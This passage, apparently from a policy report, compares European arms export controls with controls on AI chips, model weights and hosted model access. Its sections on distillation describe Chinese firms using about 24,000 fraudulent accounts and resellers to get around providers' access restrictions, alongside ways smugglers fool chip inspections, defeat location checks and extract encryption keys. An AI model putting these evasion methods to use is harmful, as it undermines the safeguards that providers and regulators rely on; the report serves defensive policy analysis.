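A supplier has a reason not to question its customers closely, because it loses the sale if the answers reveal a problem. US law reduces this incentive by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a prosecutor still has to prove that the ignorance was deliberate. According to Gioino (2026), in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, the defence of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is that the company didn't know. Senators also questioned him about an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A licensing officer with such a tie to an applicant would have to leave the case to a colleague, but export law doesn't require this of a supplier that checks its own customers.

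A company checking a buyer that orders $2 billion worth of equipment can ask for its accounts, its source of money and its contracts with tenants. Nvidia's defenders have a reasonable point that a manufacturer can't always know who uses its products. Nvidia often sells through server makers, and Teter compared chips to Dell laptops and Toyota trucks, which nobody tracks after the sale. But Dell and Toyota have millions of customers, and few of them place orders that large.

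Suppliers also differed in how soon they acted. The server maker Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed from February 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Nvidia blocked it in June 2025, a month after the Commerce Department asked for its records, according to US government dates reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Teter testified that he ordered the block after Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia check its Malaysian sites, and that Nvidia did not tell the US government about it.

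That refusal was probably the most useful thing Nvidia learned, and other suppliers could have used the information. Banks in many countries must report suspicious transactions to the authorities, and a chip rule could make suppliers report any customer they drop for failing a check. Mistaken reports would sometimes harm honest customers, so the authority would need to investigate before passing a name on. Reporting would also work better than relying on each company's conscience, because a supplier that asks hard questions would no longer simply lose the customer to a less careful competitor.

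### Identity checks by cloud and model providers

For ordinary accounts, cloud providers usually ask for little more than an email address, a telephone number and a payment card. In January 2024 BIS proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help in cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalizing the proposal. The November 2026 rule requires more investigation, but mainly for large amounts of computing.

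AI developers have gone further with some of their own models. In April 2025 OpenAI began verifying organisations that wanted to use its most advanced models through its API. Someone at the organisation shows government ID from a supported country, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder to open accounts in bulk. An end-user certificate is meant to establish who will use the goods and for what, but the ID shows only who applied for the account.

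In September 2025 Anthropic, which already refused customers located in China and some other places, also began refusing companies more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. This closed an easy route through foreign subsidiaries. Such a rule still has to define indirect ownership. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a holding company in Dubai, which owns 60 per cent of a firm in London. Multiplying the shares gives 36 per cent, so the London firm passes. If the test is control instead, the firm fails, because the Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the firm. A firm with two Chinese shareholders holding 30 per cent each would pass if their shares were counted separately and fail if they were added together.

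Determined users can get around the location and ownership tests by using other people's accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models for training their own. Much of this traffic went through resellers that spread the requests over many accounts.

Also in February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that lets people who do defensive security work use its models with fewer restrictions if they verify their identity. Companies can apply for a whole team. This is the closest of these measures to an export licence, because it starts with a named applicant and a purpose. But OpenAI makes the decision and earns money from approving applicants, much as the Norwegian logistics organisation did.

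### False alarms among a million accounts

How well any check works depends heavily on the number of customers. Suppose an AI provider has one million business accounts, and 100 of them belong to people who intend serious harm. Suppose also that its check is very good, catching 90 per cent of the bad accounts and wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the good ones. It would flag 90 bad accounts and 9,999 good ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would be bad.

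Reviewing all 10,089 alarms at half an hour each would take the provider about 5,000 hours, or a year's work for three people. But a reviewer can seldom settle a case in half an hour. A small security firm in Warsaw that asks about flaws in industrial software may be protecting a factory or planning to attack one, and its website will look the same either way. If the provider closes every flagged account instead, it loses about 110 honest customers for each dangerous one it removes.

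A second check would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. With the same accuracy, it would leave 81 bad accounts and about 100 good ones. In practice the two checks would often make the same mistakes, because both would treat new companies, unusual payment methods and hidden locations as warning signs. The other way to improve the odds is to check a smaller group.

| Who is checked | Number | Bad (assumed) | Bad ones flagged | Good ones flagged | Alarms that are right |
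|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All business accounts | 1,000,000 | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| The same, after an independent second check | 10,089 | 90 | 81 | About 100 | 45% |
| Applicants for a restricted model | 2,000 | 20 | 18 | About 20 | 48% |
| Holders of Swedish military equipment licences | 559 | 5 | 4 or 5 | 5 or 6 | 45% |

The last row describes an arms authority's position. The ISP already knows many of its exporters from regular meetings. In its yearly white paper, the Norwegian Government can name every company that reported defence exports. With ten alarms to look into, an officer can telephone every company, read the contracts and visit if necessary. Each exporter also has few foreign customers, most of them governments.

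For hosted AI, the authority would supervise perhaps a dozen model providers. It could check how each one screens its customers, but it couldn't screen the customers itself.

A provider can get close to the arms authority's position by giving its most dangerous capabilities only to approved applicants, as in the third row. It could ask each of 2,000 applicants for something like the Swiss certificate, stating the end user, purpose and place of use, and signed by someone with the authority to do so. Because of the Megaspeed case, it should also ask who is paying. Other customers would use a version with stronger safeguards, so a mistake in checking them would matter less. This works only if the safeguards hold and the restricted capabilities don't soon appear in an open-weight model.

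A provider of hosted access can also compare a customer's actual use with its stated purpose. If a hospital gets access to test its own network and then starts asking about a power company's control systems, the provider can see the change that day and ask why. The Swiss officials couldn't do this with the grenades, and a developer can't do it once it has handed over its weights.

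## Setting conditions on re-export

Even an honest buyer may later want to give or sell an item to someone the licensing officer never considered. Switzerland's main protection against this is the non-re-export declaration, in which the buyer's government signs a promise not to pass war materiel on. The Swiss rules set no end date for this promise.

The penalties for breaking a promise not to re-export are modest. Under the Swiss Federal Council's *Ordinance on War Materiel* (1998), SECO may take precautionary measures if there is evidence of a breach, and the economics ministry decides whether to revoke the licence. Revoking it doesn't recover ammunition that has already been re-exported. Buyers have reason to keep the promise mainly because they will want spare parts and new licences, which Switzerland can withhold, as it did with the UAE in 2012. Switzerland therefore has little leverage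 over a government that wants nothing more from it.

### Swiss refusals over Ukraine

Germany kept its promise not to re-export Swiss arms without consent, even when it had strong reasons to break it. In 2022 it twice asked Switzerland for consent to give Ukraine 12,400 rounds for the Gepard, an anti-aircraft tank that can shoot down drones and cruise missiles. Germany had bought the rounds decades earlier, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland eases arms export rules as its industry is shunned by Europe*. Switzerland refused both times. It also refused Denmark, which wanted to pass on about 20 armoured vehicles, Spain, which offered two anti-aircraft guns, and the Netherlands. Switzerland applied its ban on exports to countries at war and its neutrality rule of equal treatment to re-exports as well.

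The same limit applied to new sales. The Federal Council approved the sale of Leopard tanks by the Swiss arms company RUAG to Germany, but the contract rules out resale to Ukraine, according to *Sicherheit als Standortfaktor* (2026), a paper by the Swiss business federation economiesuisse.

The declarations worked in the narrow sense that four governments wanted to help Ukraine and there is no public sign that any of them sent these arms despite them. But the UAE had signed a similar promise and gave Swiss grenades to Jordan without asking permission. Re-export conditions restrain buyers who take them seriously, and exporters usually have the least reason to worry about those buyers.

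### How much business Switzerland lost

Swissinfo reports that the Netherlands stopped buying Swiss weapons and that Germany excluded Swiss manufacturers from bidding for a large order. Bluewin's *Germany wants to buy fewer Swiss weapons* describes a letter in which the German government told the Swiss procurement office that it would exclude Swiss firms from certain purchases because of the blocked ammunition. A Swiss company that asked about a German army order for 100,000 camouflage nets also had difficulty, according to Swissinfo. The German reply concerned firms from the European Free Trade Association, which includes Norway as well as Switzerland, so this case is weaker evidence that the re-export refusals were the cause.

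The export figures are less dramatic. The totals for 2022 and 2023 are calculated from the reported fall of CHF 258 million, or 27 per cent.

| Year | Swiss war materiel exports | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About CHF 955 million | |
| 2023 | About CHF 697 million | −27% |
| 2024 | CHF 664.7 million | −5% |
| 2025 | CHF 948.2 million | +43% |

The fall in Swiss arms exports in 2023 may owe less to a boycott than it appears, because a CHF 194 million contract to supply Qatar with air defence systems for the football World Cup had also ended. If all of that money counted in 2022, the end of the contract explains three quarters of the fall, and other exports dropped by only about 8 per cent. By 2025 sales were almost back to the 2022 level, although the law had not yet changed. Germany bought CHF 386 million worth that year, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Arms Exports Jump as European Defense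 Spending Booms*. That is about 41 per cent of the total, whereas economiesuisse puts Germany's share since 2004 at just under a quarter.

Supporters of a looser law reasonably point out that deliveries follow contracts by a year or more, so a lost tender shows up late in the export figures. European governments were also raising their defence budgets quickly, so Swiss firms could match their 2022 sales and still lose ground to competitors. economiesuisse adds that about 60 per cent of exports are parts and assemblies, and worries that the manufacture of finished systems will move abroad. Swiss firms were excluded from some purchases, but the figures do not show the industry collapsing.

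### The revision of December 2025

The reform began as a much smaller proposal in 2021, when the Federal Council asked parliament for the power to depart from the licensing criteria in exceptional circumstances. Parliament refused, and campaigners then withdrew a popular initiative against arms exports to countries in civil war. The stricter law took effect on 1 May 2022, about two months after Russia invaded Ukraine.

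The Swiss Federal Council tried again with its *Botschaft zur Änderung des Kriegsmaterialgesetzes* (2025), a formal proposal to parliament. In the consultation beforehand, 34 of the 50 responses supported the idea. Five of the ten business and security groups that responded wanted to go further, and some proposed lifting the ban on exports to countries at war for all partner states. Parliament did roughly that. The lower house approved the changes by 120 votes to 63, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss lawmakers vote to ease weapons exports*, and the final text, the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Bundesgesetz über das Kriegsmaterial* (2025), dates from 19 December 2025.

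| Subject | Old law | Revised law |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration from a government buyer | General rule | Only if the Federal Council demands it on foreign policy, neutrality or security grounds |
| Parts and assemblies | SECO may waive the declaration if the buyer builds them into a product | No declaration, in principle, for parts supplied within an international value chain |
| Partner state at war | No licence | Licence, unless circumstances are exceptional and Swiss interests require a refusal |
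| Departure from the criteria | Not possible | Possible in exceptional circumstances, by a single decision or by an ordinance of up to four years |

If the Federal Council departs from the criteria in a single decision, it must inform parliament's security committees within 24 hours. It can extend an ordinance only once, and must then propose a change to the law or let the ordinance lapse.

The reach of the revision depends on the list of partner states, which the Federal Council sets by ordinance. The list had 25 states when parliament voted. In May 2026 the government added Iceland and ten EU members, mostly in eastern Europe, from 1 July, on the grounds that they already apply the same control principles as Switzerland (Swiss Federal Council, *Export control exemptions to apply to all EU and EFTA states*, 2026). This brought the list to 36, so voters decided on a wider exemption than the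 one parliament had debated.

The new rule on declarations covers any government buyer, not only the 36, so the law no longer obliges Switzerland to demand a declaration from the UAE. Officials will be able to leave one out, though that seems very unlikely after the grenades.

### What the revised law keeps

Every export still needs a licence. The grounds for refusal that concern human rights and the protection of civilians also remain.

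The main change to re-export is when Switzerland decides. Previously, it decided when a buyer asked to re-export to a named third country. As economiesuisse explains, the authorities will now decide before the original export whether a later transfer would be acceptable. The buyer will know from the start whether it can re-export, but Switzerland will have to decide with much less information. An official who licensed the Gepard rounds decades ago, for example, could not have foreseen the war in Ukraine.

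Neutrality law still rules out direct deliveries to Ukraine, whatever the War Materiel Act allows. Indirect deliveries also look unlikely. economiesuisse, which campaigned for the revision, accepts that officials must check each application for the risk that the buyer will pass the arms to a country in an international war. Switzerland's Social Democrats campaigned against the revision but read it the same way, arguing that the government will keep demanding declarations because it has always held that neutrality forbids re-export to Ukraine (SP Schweiz, 2025). The revision is also not retroactive, so Germany still may not give away the 12,400 rounds. According to Swissinfo, the German ambassador, Markus Potzel, sees "no guarantee" that his country could "freely dispose" of Swiss-made weapons in future.

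The revision also probably does not remove what Swissmem's *Security requires industrial capabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the industry association, calls the "NATO blocker". European governments fear that if NATO went to war, Switzerland would stop supplying all of its members at once. The Federal Council says that a partner state at war may keep receiving Swiss arms provided that it does not use them in that war, which is little help to an army running out of ammunition. In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Israel on one side and Iran on the other, the government ruled out war materiel licences for the states involved while the conflict lasted. The Federal Council's *Iran conflict* (2026) gives neutrality as the reason. The United States was a partner state at the time, and the same reasoning would still apply under the revised law.

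### The vote of 29 November 2026

Opponents needed 50,000 signatures to force a vote and submitted 58,767 valid ones, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Référendum contre la modification du 19 décembre 2025 de la loi fédérale* (2026). The revision passed with 54.3 per cent in favour, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026).

President Guy Parmelin argued that the Swiss army needs a domestic arms industry. That industry, he said, cannot survive on Swiss orders alone and must become indispensable to its partners' supply chains. The government had argued in its proposal that a neutral country has no allies to rely on in a crisis, and that foreign manufacturers would serve their own governments first unless they also needed Swiss parts. Swissmem counts about 14,000 jobs in the industry.

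The opposing alliance of left-wing parties, the Protestant party and campaign groups called the revision a "total free pass" for exports to partner states, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss to vote on exporting war materiel*. The alliance also called the changes "absurd", arguing that they would mainly benefit arms companies and still keep weapons from Ukraine. Keaten (2026) reports in *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* that critics feared lawless states and extremists would get Swiss arms more easily.

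"Free pass" is an exaggeration, since SECO can still refuse. The worry about onward sales is more serious. Supporters reply that partner states apply similar controls, but states with similar controls can make quite different decisions, as Sweden, Norway and Switzerland did about Saudi Arabia during the Yemen war. The partner's judgement will now often determine where a Swiss component or rifle goes. Opponents also had a fair complaint about process. They said they had withdrawn their initiative on condition that the government would not get the power to depart from the criteria, and parliament granted that power four years later. The popular vote answers this complaint at least in part.

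It is still unclear how the rules will work in practice, as Bernet (2026) noted after the vote in *Die Schweiz lockert Regeln für Rüstungsexport*. Much depends on how often the Federal Council demands declarations.

### Swedish consent and foreign products with local parts

Sweden also requires buyers to get permission before re-exporting its weapons, but it has often agreed. In 2025 the ISP granted 16 licences for other countries to pass Swedish-made equipment to Ukraine, according to the Swedish Government. It also granted 47 licences for donations by the Swedish state and 24 for sales by Swedish companies. Most of the donated and transferred equipment was for ground combat or rocket systems. Sweden's example suggests that Switzerland's customers objected less to needing permission than to knowing they would be refused.

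When Swiss parts go into a foreign product, SECO decides whether the re-export condition applies by comparing the parts' manufacturing cost with that of the finished product. The limit is 50 per cent for partner states and 30 per cent for others. For example, if Swiss parts cost CHF 400,000 and go into a vehicle that costs CHF 1 million to build, their 40 per cent share is below the limit for a German manufacturer but above it for a Brazilian one. For deliveries to private manufacturers worth CHF 100,000 or more, SECO also asks for confirmation that the buyer will build the parts into a product and not re-export them unchanged.

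Once a German company has built the vehicle, German rules govern where it goes. Swiss parts can therefore reach Ukraine inside a German vehicle, although Swiss ammunition cannot be sent there. The revised statute mentions supply chains but no percentage, so the government will have to decide whether to keep the 50 per cent limit.

Sweden and Norway have traditionally used a jointly developed weapon's national identity to decide whose rules apply when the partner sells it on. Under the Swedish guidelines, Swedish rules apply if the weapon has a predominantly Swedish identity, while the partner country's rules can apply if its identity is mainly foreign. Norway lets the partner's rules govern a joint product that does not appear Norwegian. An identity test is vaguer than a percentage but harder to manipulate, because a manufacturer can move costs between invoices more easily than it can change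 a weapon's national identity.

### Copied and fine-tuned model weights

Sweden, Switzerland and Norway would usually be in Germany's position with frontier AI, holding something another government had licensed on conditions. For example, a hospital group in Basel might receive the weights of an American model after promising not to pass them on. It trains the model further on medical records, compresses it to run on cheaper chips, and gives it to a clinic in Dubai. The hospital might argue that this is a new, Swiss model.

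A component rule based on computation would cover the hospital's adapted model. If the original training took 10^26 operations and the hospital added 5 × 10^24, a large amount for a hospital, the original would still account for about 95 per cent of the total. That share would fall to half only if the hospital matched the developer's computation. An identity test would also cover the adapted model, since it keeps nearly all the abilities that made the original worth controlling. The condition should therefore cover adapted versions. It could exempt small files of adjustments that are useless without the original model, because the recipient would need its own lawful copy.

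A leak is fairly easy to notice if the copy becomes public. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared online, and users noticed that its answers were much like those of a model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it, and said the company had watermarked that copy. A developer that marks each customer's copy differently can trace a leak to its source.

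Marks don't help if the developer never sees the copy. If the clinic in Dubai ran the model on its own servers, neither the developer nor the licensing office would have any reason to look there, and the breach would probably be discovered only if an employee reported it. The Swiss grenades appeared in a battlefield photograph, but a copied file leaves no comparable evidence.

The condition would also drive some customers away, as Switzerland found. If customers expect a refusal whenever they ask to share an adapted model, some will choose an open-weight model, which needs nobody's consent. A workable licence would give advance consent to adapt the model and share it within a named group, and require a new application to share it with anyone else.

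### Training on another model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this. That month OpenAI also told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was distilling its models, and Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying how its Gemini model reasons.

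A component rule would miss all of this copying. If each exchange contained about 1,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the training data for DeepSeek's V3. The copied material is more valuable than its volume suggests because the answers show worked reasoning that ordinary text seldom includes.

The provider is in the best position to notice that its model is being copied, because it can see thousands of accounts sending similar prompts, or many accounts sharing one payment method. It has to notice while the copying is under way, since the evidence afterwards is poor. For example, a new model that calls itself Claude or ChatGPT may have picked up the name from the many chatbot answers already on the web. A licensing office would not know about the copying unless the provider reported it.

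A ban on passing a model's answers to third parties would be unworkable, since customers pay for answers in order to publish, send or sell them. A narrower condition could forbid using the answers in bulk to train a competing model. The big providers' terms of service already forbid this, so the law would add a public penalty and a duty to report. Critics can fairly point out that these companies trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking. That weakens the commercial objection to copying more than the security objection, which is that the copy may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

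### Resold access to hosted models

Reselling access to a hosted model is often legitimate. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models with Anthropic's agreement, and thousands of software products send their users' questions to another company's model. SECO's condition for parts, that the buyer builds them into a product and does not re-export them unchanged, would be a useful test for resellers. An application that answers only tax questions would pass. A website that forwards any request to the model and returns the raw answer would need the provider's consent and have to identify its own customers.

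Providers have a reasonable chance of catching resale that breaks such a condition. For example, chemistry questions in six languages at all hours would suggest resale if the account were registered to a small accounting firm. The provider or an official can also buy access from a reseller that advertises openly, send test questions, and trace them to an account. Sharing inside a company is harder to catch. If a firm in Singapore lets its affiliate in Shanghai use its account through the Singapore office's network, the traffic looks normal. The provider can end access as soon as it discovers a violation, and a duty to report dropped customers would make as much sense for AI providers as for chip suppliers.

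### Sublet computing power

A data centre may rent its chips to an approved tenant that then sublets them. The chip maker does not see these arrangements. The data centre operator knows its own tenant, how busy the chips are and which network addresses connect to them, but a subtenant can connect through the tenant's network, so only the tenant is sure to know who is using the chips. In the Megaspeed case, journalists learned about the possible users from internal company records.

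A condition could forbid subletting without consent and require the tenant to give the operator the name and owner of anyone who receives a login. A tenant could still lie, but it would have to falsify records that an auditor could compare with payments. The operator could no longer claim that it had no duty to ask who the users were. It also has its own reason to want the names, because subletting to Chinese companies can take a data centre above the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

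Discovering a breach late also does less harm with rented computing power than with model weights. An operator that learns of a forbidden subtenant can cut it off the same day. The subtenant keeps any model it has already trained but gets no more computing power.

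## Inspecting after delivery

Buyers who break a re-export condition rarely report it. Switzerland learned from the press that its grenades had reached Syria, and Sweden learned the same way that its launcher was in Myanmar. Both countries now send officials abroad on post-shipment inspections to check whether buyers still have certain weapons.

The United States started the first post-delivery inspection programme, Blue Lantern, in 1990, and its inspections can cover almost any military export. Bromley, Héau and Maletta (2022) found that several other states concentrate on small arms, complete weapon systems and risky buyers, in *Post-shipment On-site Inspections*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Some states have the power to inspect but have used it only a few times.

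### How an inspection runs

An exporting state's officials have no authority to inspect in another country, so the state needs the buyer's consent, and the best time to ask is before the sale. The exporting state usually adds a consent clause to the end-user certificate. Varisco and Bromley (2022), in *Good Practice Guide on Post-shipment On-site Inspections of Military Materiel*, suggest wording that gives the exporting state "the right to verify the end use and end-use location" of any item at any time. A buyer worried about its sovereignty may also want the clause to say that the two governments will agree on the time and place. Germany agrees on these with the buyer's government and sends two officials after giving notice, according to GRIP (2021), a Belgian research group.

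Advance notice of an inspection gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare, for example by borrowing rifles from another unit to cover for missing ones. Serial numbers are the main protection against this. Before the visit, the inspectors list the weapons and their serial numbers, ask the buyer where each one is, and agree on which sites they will see. The manufacturer can show them where to find the markings. If the weapons are spread over a large country, the inspectors may check only some of them or ask the buyer to gather them in a few places.

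Inspections can also start by video. In 2021 Mexican officials showed German inspectors weapons and serial numbers by video from 21 locations, with physical checks to follow. The Swiss Times reported a similar case in *India shows Swiss inspectors weapons mainly by video*. Video is better than a letter, but the buyer chooses what the camera shows.

Inspectors compare the weapons' serial numbers with their list and the buyer's inventory, take photographs and look at how the buyer stores the weapons. If something is missing, they ask for an explanation and record it in a report for the embassy and the licensing authority. The exporting state may then stop issuing licences to that buyer while it investigates, and may also suspend existing ones. Varisco and Bromley recommend treating a refusal to admit inspectors like a proven diversion. Otherwise, a buyer that had diverted weapons would do better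 to keep the inspectors out.

### Swiss, Swedish and Norwegian practice

| Country | Inspections since | Weapons covered | Exempt buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | November 2012 | Finished war materiel sold to governments | 36 partner states |
| Germany | 2015 | At first, small arms and light weapons | EU, NATO and equivalent states |
| Sweden | March 2022 | Five types of anti-tank and portable air-defence weapons | 39 partner countries |
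| Norway | No known programme | | |

Switzerland has the most experience of the three countries with these inspections. Government buyers in about a hundred countries must agree to inspections before they can receive Swiss war materiel, and most do, according to SECO's *Le contrôle à l'exportation suisse des Armes légères et de petit calibre*. In 2025 SECO checked small arms and accessories in Jordan, North Macedonia, Iceland, Turkey and South Korea. Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today* puts the total at about 70 inspections in 42 countries. That is about five a year, so SECO would need about 20 years to visit all hundred countries once. But it has gone back to some countries and never visited others.

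Switzerland exported 10 assault rifles and 30 sub-machine guns to Lebanon in 2016, but inspectors could later verify only nine of the 40. Swissinfo reported that nobody knew whether the other 31 had gone to someone else or whether Lebanon had withheld access. Switzerland stopped further exports to Lebanon anyway. Checks there in 2013 and 2015 had found no problems, so a clean inspection is weak evidence of what a buyer will do with its next delivery.

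The result in Jordan in February 2025 was similar, but the response was milder. Inspectors could verify only slightly more than a third of the materiel. Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors* reported that Jordan did not let them see certain weapons and that they found "no trace" of others. SECO said it would take the result into account when Jordan next applied. The UAE had given the Swiss grenades to Jordan, so there was a good case for a firmer response.

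Swiss officials disagree about whether inspections are worth the resources they take. SECO considers them probably the most effective way to prevent unauthorised transfers. The Swiss Federal Audit Office (EFK) found them very resource-intensive and less effective than audits of manufacturers in Switzerland, and recommended cutting them back or outsourcing them to free staff for those audits. An audit in Switzerland could not have shown that 31 guns in Lebanon were unaccounted for, although the EFK is right that five visits a year can check only a small part of what Switzerland sells.

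Switzerland will probably carry out fewer inspections. The inspection right is part of the non-re-export declaration, which the revised War Materiel Act will no longer require from every government buyer. The list of exempt partner states has also grown. Malta, Croatia and Cyprus, three of the six countries that SECO inspected in 2024 (SECO, *Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial im Jahr 2024*, 2025), joined it in July 2026. Parts and assemblies, which make up more than half of Swiss exports, never needed the inspection clause.

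The ISP's inspections cover only five types of weapon, which the Swedish Government chose because it considers them the light weapons most likely to be diverted. The choice is sensible, because a shoulder-fired missile is easy to hide and valuable to a militia. But the inspections, like the end-user certificates, do not cover launchers made in India. The Government will evaluate the system within three years of the first visit.

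Norway seems not to inspect. SIPRI (2021) counted at least eight states besides the United States that had carried out an inspection, but did not name Norway. Nor does Varisco and Bromley's 2022 list, which may be incomplete. Norway has as good a reason to inspect as Switzerland had, because of the naval boats that ended up in Nigeria. Inspections would strain DEKSA, which has 32 permanent staff, more than the ISP, which had 124 employees in 2025 (ISP, *Årsredovisning 2025*), though the ISP also screens foreign investments.

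### How many items to check

An inspector who cannot check every item can still detect missing ones by checking a random sample. Suppose a licence covers 1,000 servers and the buyer has secretly sold 50. The chance that the first server the inspector picks is present is 950 in 1,000. If it is, the chance for the second is 949 in 999, and so on. Multiplying 57 such fractions gives about 0.049, the chance that all 57 servers are present, so the inspector has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

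The sample has to be much larger if fewer servers are missing.

| Missing out of 1,000 | Chance that a check of 57 finds a gap | Servers to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 57 |
| 10 | 45% | 258 |
| 5 | 25% | 450 |
| 1 | 6% | 950 |

This is less of a problem for chips than for missiles, because five stolen servers are of little use for training a large model, while one stolen missile can bring down an airliner.

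The calculation assumes that the inspector has a complete list of the servers and picks the sample from it at random, that the buyer produces every server picked, and that each one is genuine. If the buyer chooses which 57 to show, the inspector learns almost nothing, and a buyer who refuses to open one hall could hide all 50 missing servers. In March 2026 US prosecutors alleged that people diverting servers to China had set out non-working dummies for inspectors and moved serial-number labels onto them. Because labels are weak evidence, the inspector should switch each sampled server on and have every chip identify itself with the cryptographic key that the manufacturer built into it. This also reveals whether someone has removed chips from the server.

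A buyer with several data centres could also move servers from one to the next ahead of the inspectors. Visiting all the sites on the same day would prevent this, as would a register listing each chip's serial number, owner and location. The register would have to cover broken chips too, or an owner could claim to have scrapped any that were missing.

### Chips that report their location

Inspections would be cheaper if the exporting state knew which sites to visit. Lewis and Maletta (2022), in *Post-shipment On-site Inspections and Stockpile Management Assistance*, suggest that tracking technologies could solve some of the problems inspectors face with weapons. AI chips are better suited to tracking than rifles because they already have power, a network connection and a built-in cryptographic key.

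The usual proposal for checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply after four milliseconds, the signal travelled at most about 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 400 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by adding delay but can't make it look closer.

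As introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported advanced chips. Licence holders would also have had to report any chip they learned was in the wrong place or had been tampered with. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that estimates a chip's location. Customers could choose whether to install it, so it is of limited use against smugglers.

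There are two main technical objections to checking a chip's location by its reply time. A slow connection can make an honest data centre in Malaysia look as if it could be in China, so a late reply justifies a visit but doesn't prove diversion. The owner also has physical control of the chip, and may disconnect it from the internet or extract its key and use it to reply from somewhere else. Inspectors can detect disconnection, because a chip that stops replying puts its site on the list to inspect. Extracting keys from thousands of chips would be much harder, though a smuggler with enough at stake might manage it.

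Hardware that reports to a foreign government may be hard to sell. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors and warned that hackers could exploit such features. That warning applies most strongly to a remote off switch. A location check needs only a signed reply and can work without revealing what the chip is computing. Experience with arms also suggests that buyers may accept more than sellers fear, since most governments that Switzerland asks agree to let inspectors into their armouries. However, a private cloud company has more alternative suppliers than an army buying one particular gun.

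Location verification would have done little about Megaspeed's alleged rentals. A customer in China may be using a chip that is verified to be in Malaysia, so the inspector still needs the data centre's tenant list, payment records and power use.

### Inspecting the security of model weights

Inspectors can count servers, but an illegal copy of model weights won't be on any list they could sample from. Inspections therefore have to cover how hard the weights are to copy.

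RAND, an American research organisation, published five security levels for this purpose in 2024.

| Level | Attackers that the security should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber services |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those services |

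A licence could set the security level a buyer must reach. The Basel hospital group from the re-export example would be unlikely to reach SL3 without outside help. An officer who thought a foreign intelligence service might want the model would have good reason to refuse a licence for the weights and suggest hosted access instead.

Inspectors can check and test many of the protections. They can see how many people have permission to read the file, whether two of them must approve any copying, and whether the buyer screens its staff. They can also test limits on outgoing data, which were among the more than 100 security measures Anthropic introduced for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. With a limit of ten megabits per second, a one-terabyte file would take more than nine days to leave the building. An inspector could try to send out a large dummy file and see how long the buyer takes to notice.

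Access logs are useful but can mislead. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. According to prosecutors, he pasted material into a notes application on his work laptop, saved it as PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. A colleague also scanned his badge at the office while he was in China, so an inspector reading the badge records would have seen nothing wrong. Model weights would be much harder to copy this way because of their size, but an administrator who can read the weights may also be able to edit the logs.

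Encryption could make an inspection more conclusive. The developer would encrypt the weights and release the key only to a chip that proved it was running approved software, so a stolen file would be useless without the key. The developer's own records would then show how many machines could run the model. But in October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts the secret keys this kind of protection depends on by connecting equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which a licensed buyer always has.

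Even a perfect inspection would not rule out a copy, because someone may have made one before the inspectors arrived, or before the buyer tightened its security to qualify for the licence.

### Checking a hosted model's records

Inspectors can check hosted access without travelling abroad, because the provider knows who opened each account, who pays for it, which network addresses connect to it and how much it uses. The provider may also have the customer's requests and the model's answers. The exporting state can make access to these records a condition of the provider's licence, without asking a foreign government for permission. This is similar to the company audits that the EFK preferred to trips abroad.

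AI providers may delete their records before an inspection. OpenAI, for example, has by default kept requests made through its API for up to 30 days and let some business customers opt for no storage. An annual inspection would therefore miss most of the year's requests. A licence could require providers to keep account and payment records for several years, as Norway requires of exporters, and to keep the text of conversations only for restricted models or flagged accounts. Keeping all conversations would create a store of medical, legal and commercial secrets that would attract thieves.

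The provider's safety staff can usually read flagged conversations, and police and courts can demand data. In 2025 a federal court in New York, hearing newspapers' copyright claims, ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. American authorities can also require American companies to produce data stored abroad. A Swedish licensing officer has no such power over an American provider and would need the American government's cooperation or a term in the provider's contract with its Swedish customers.

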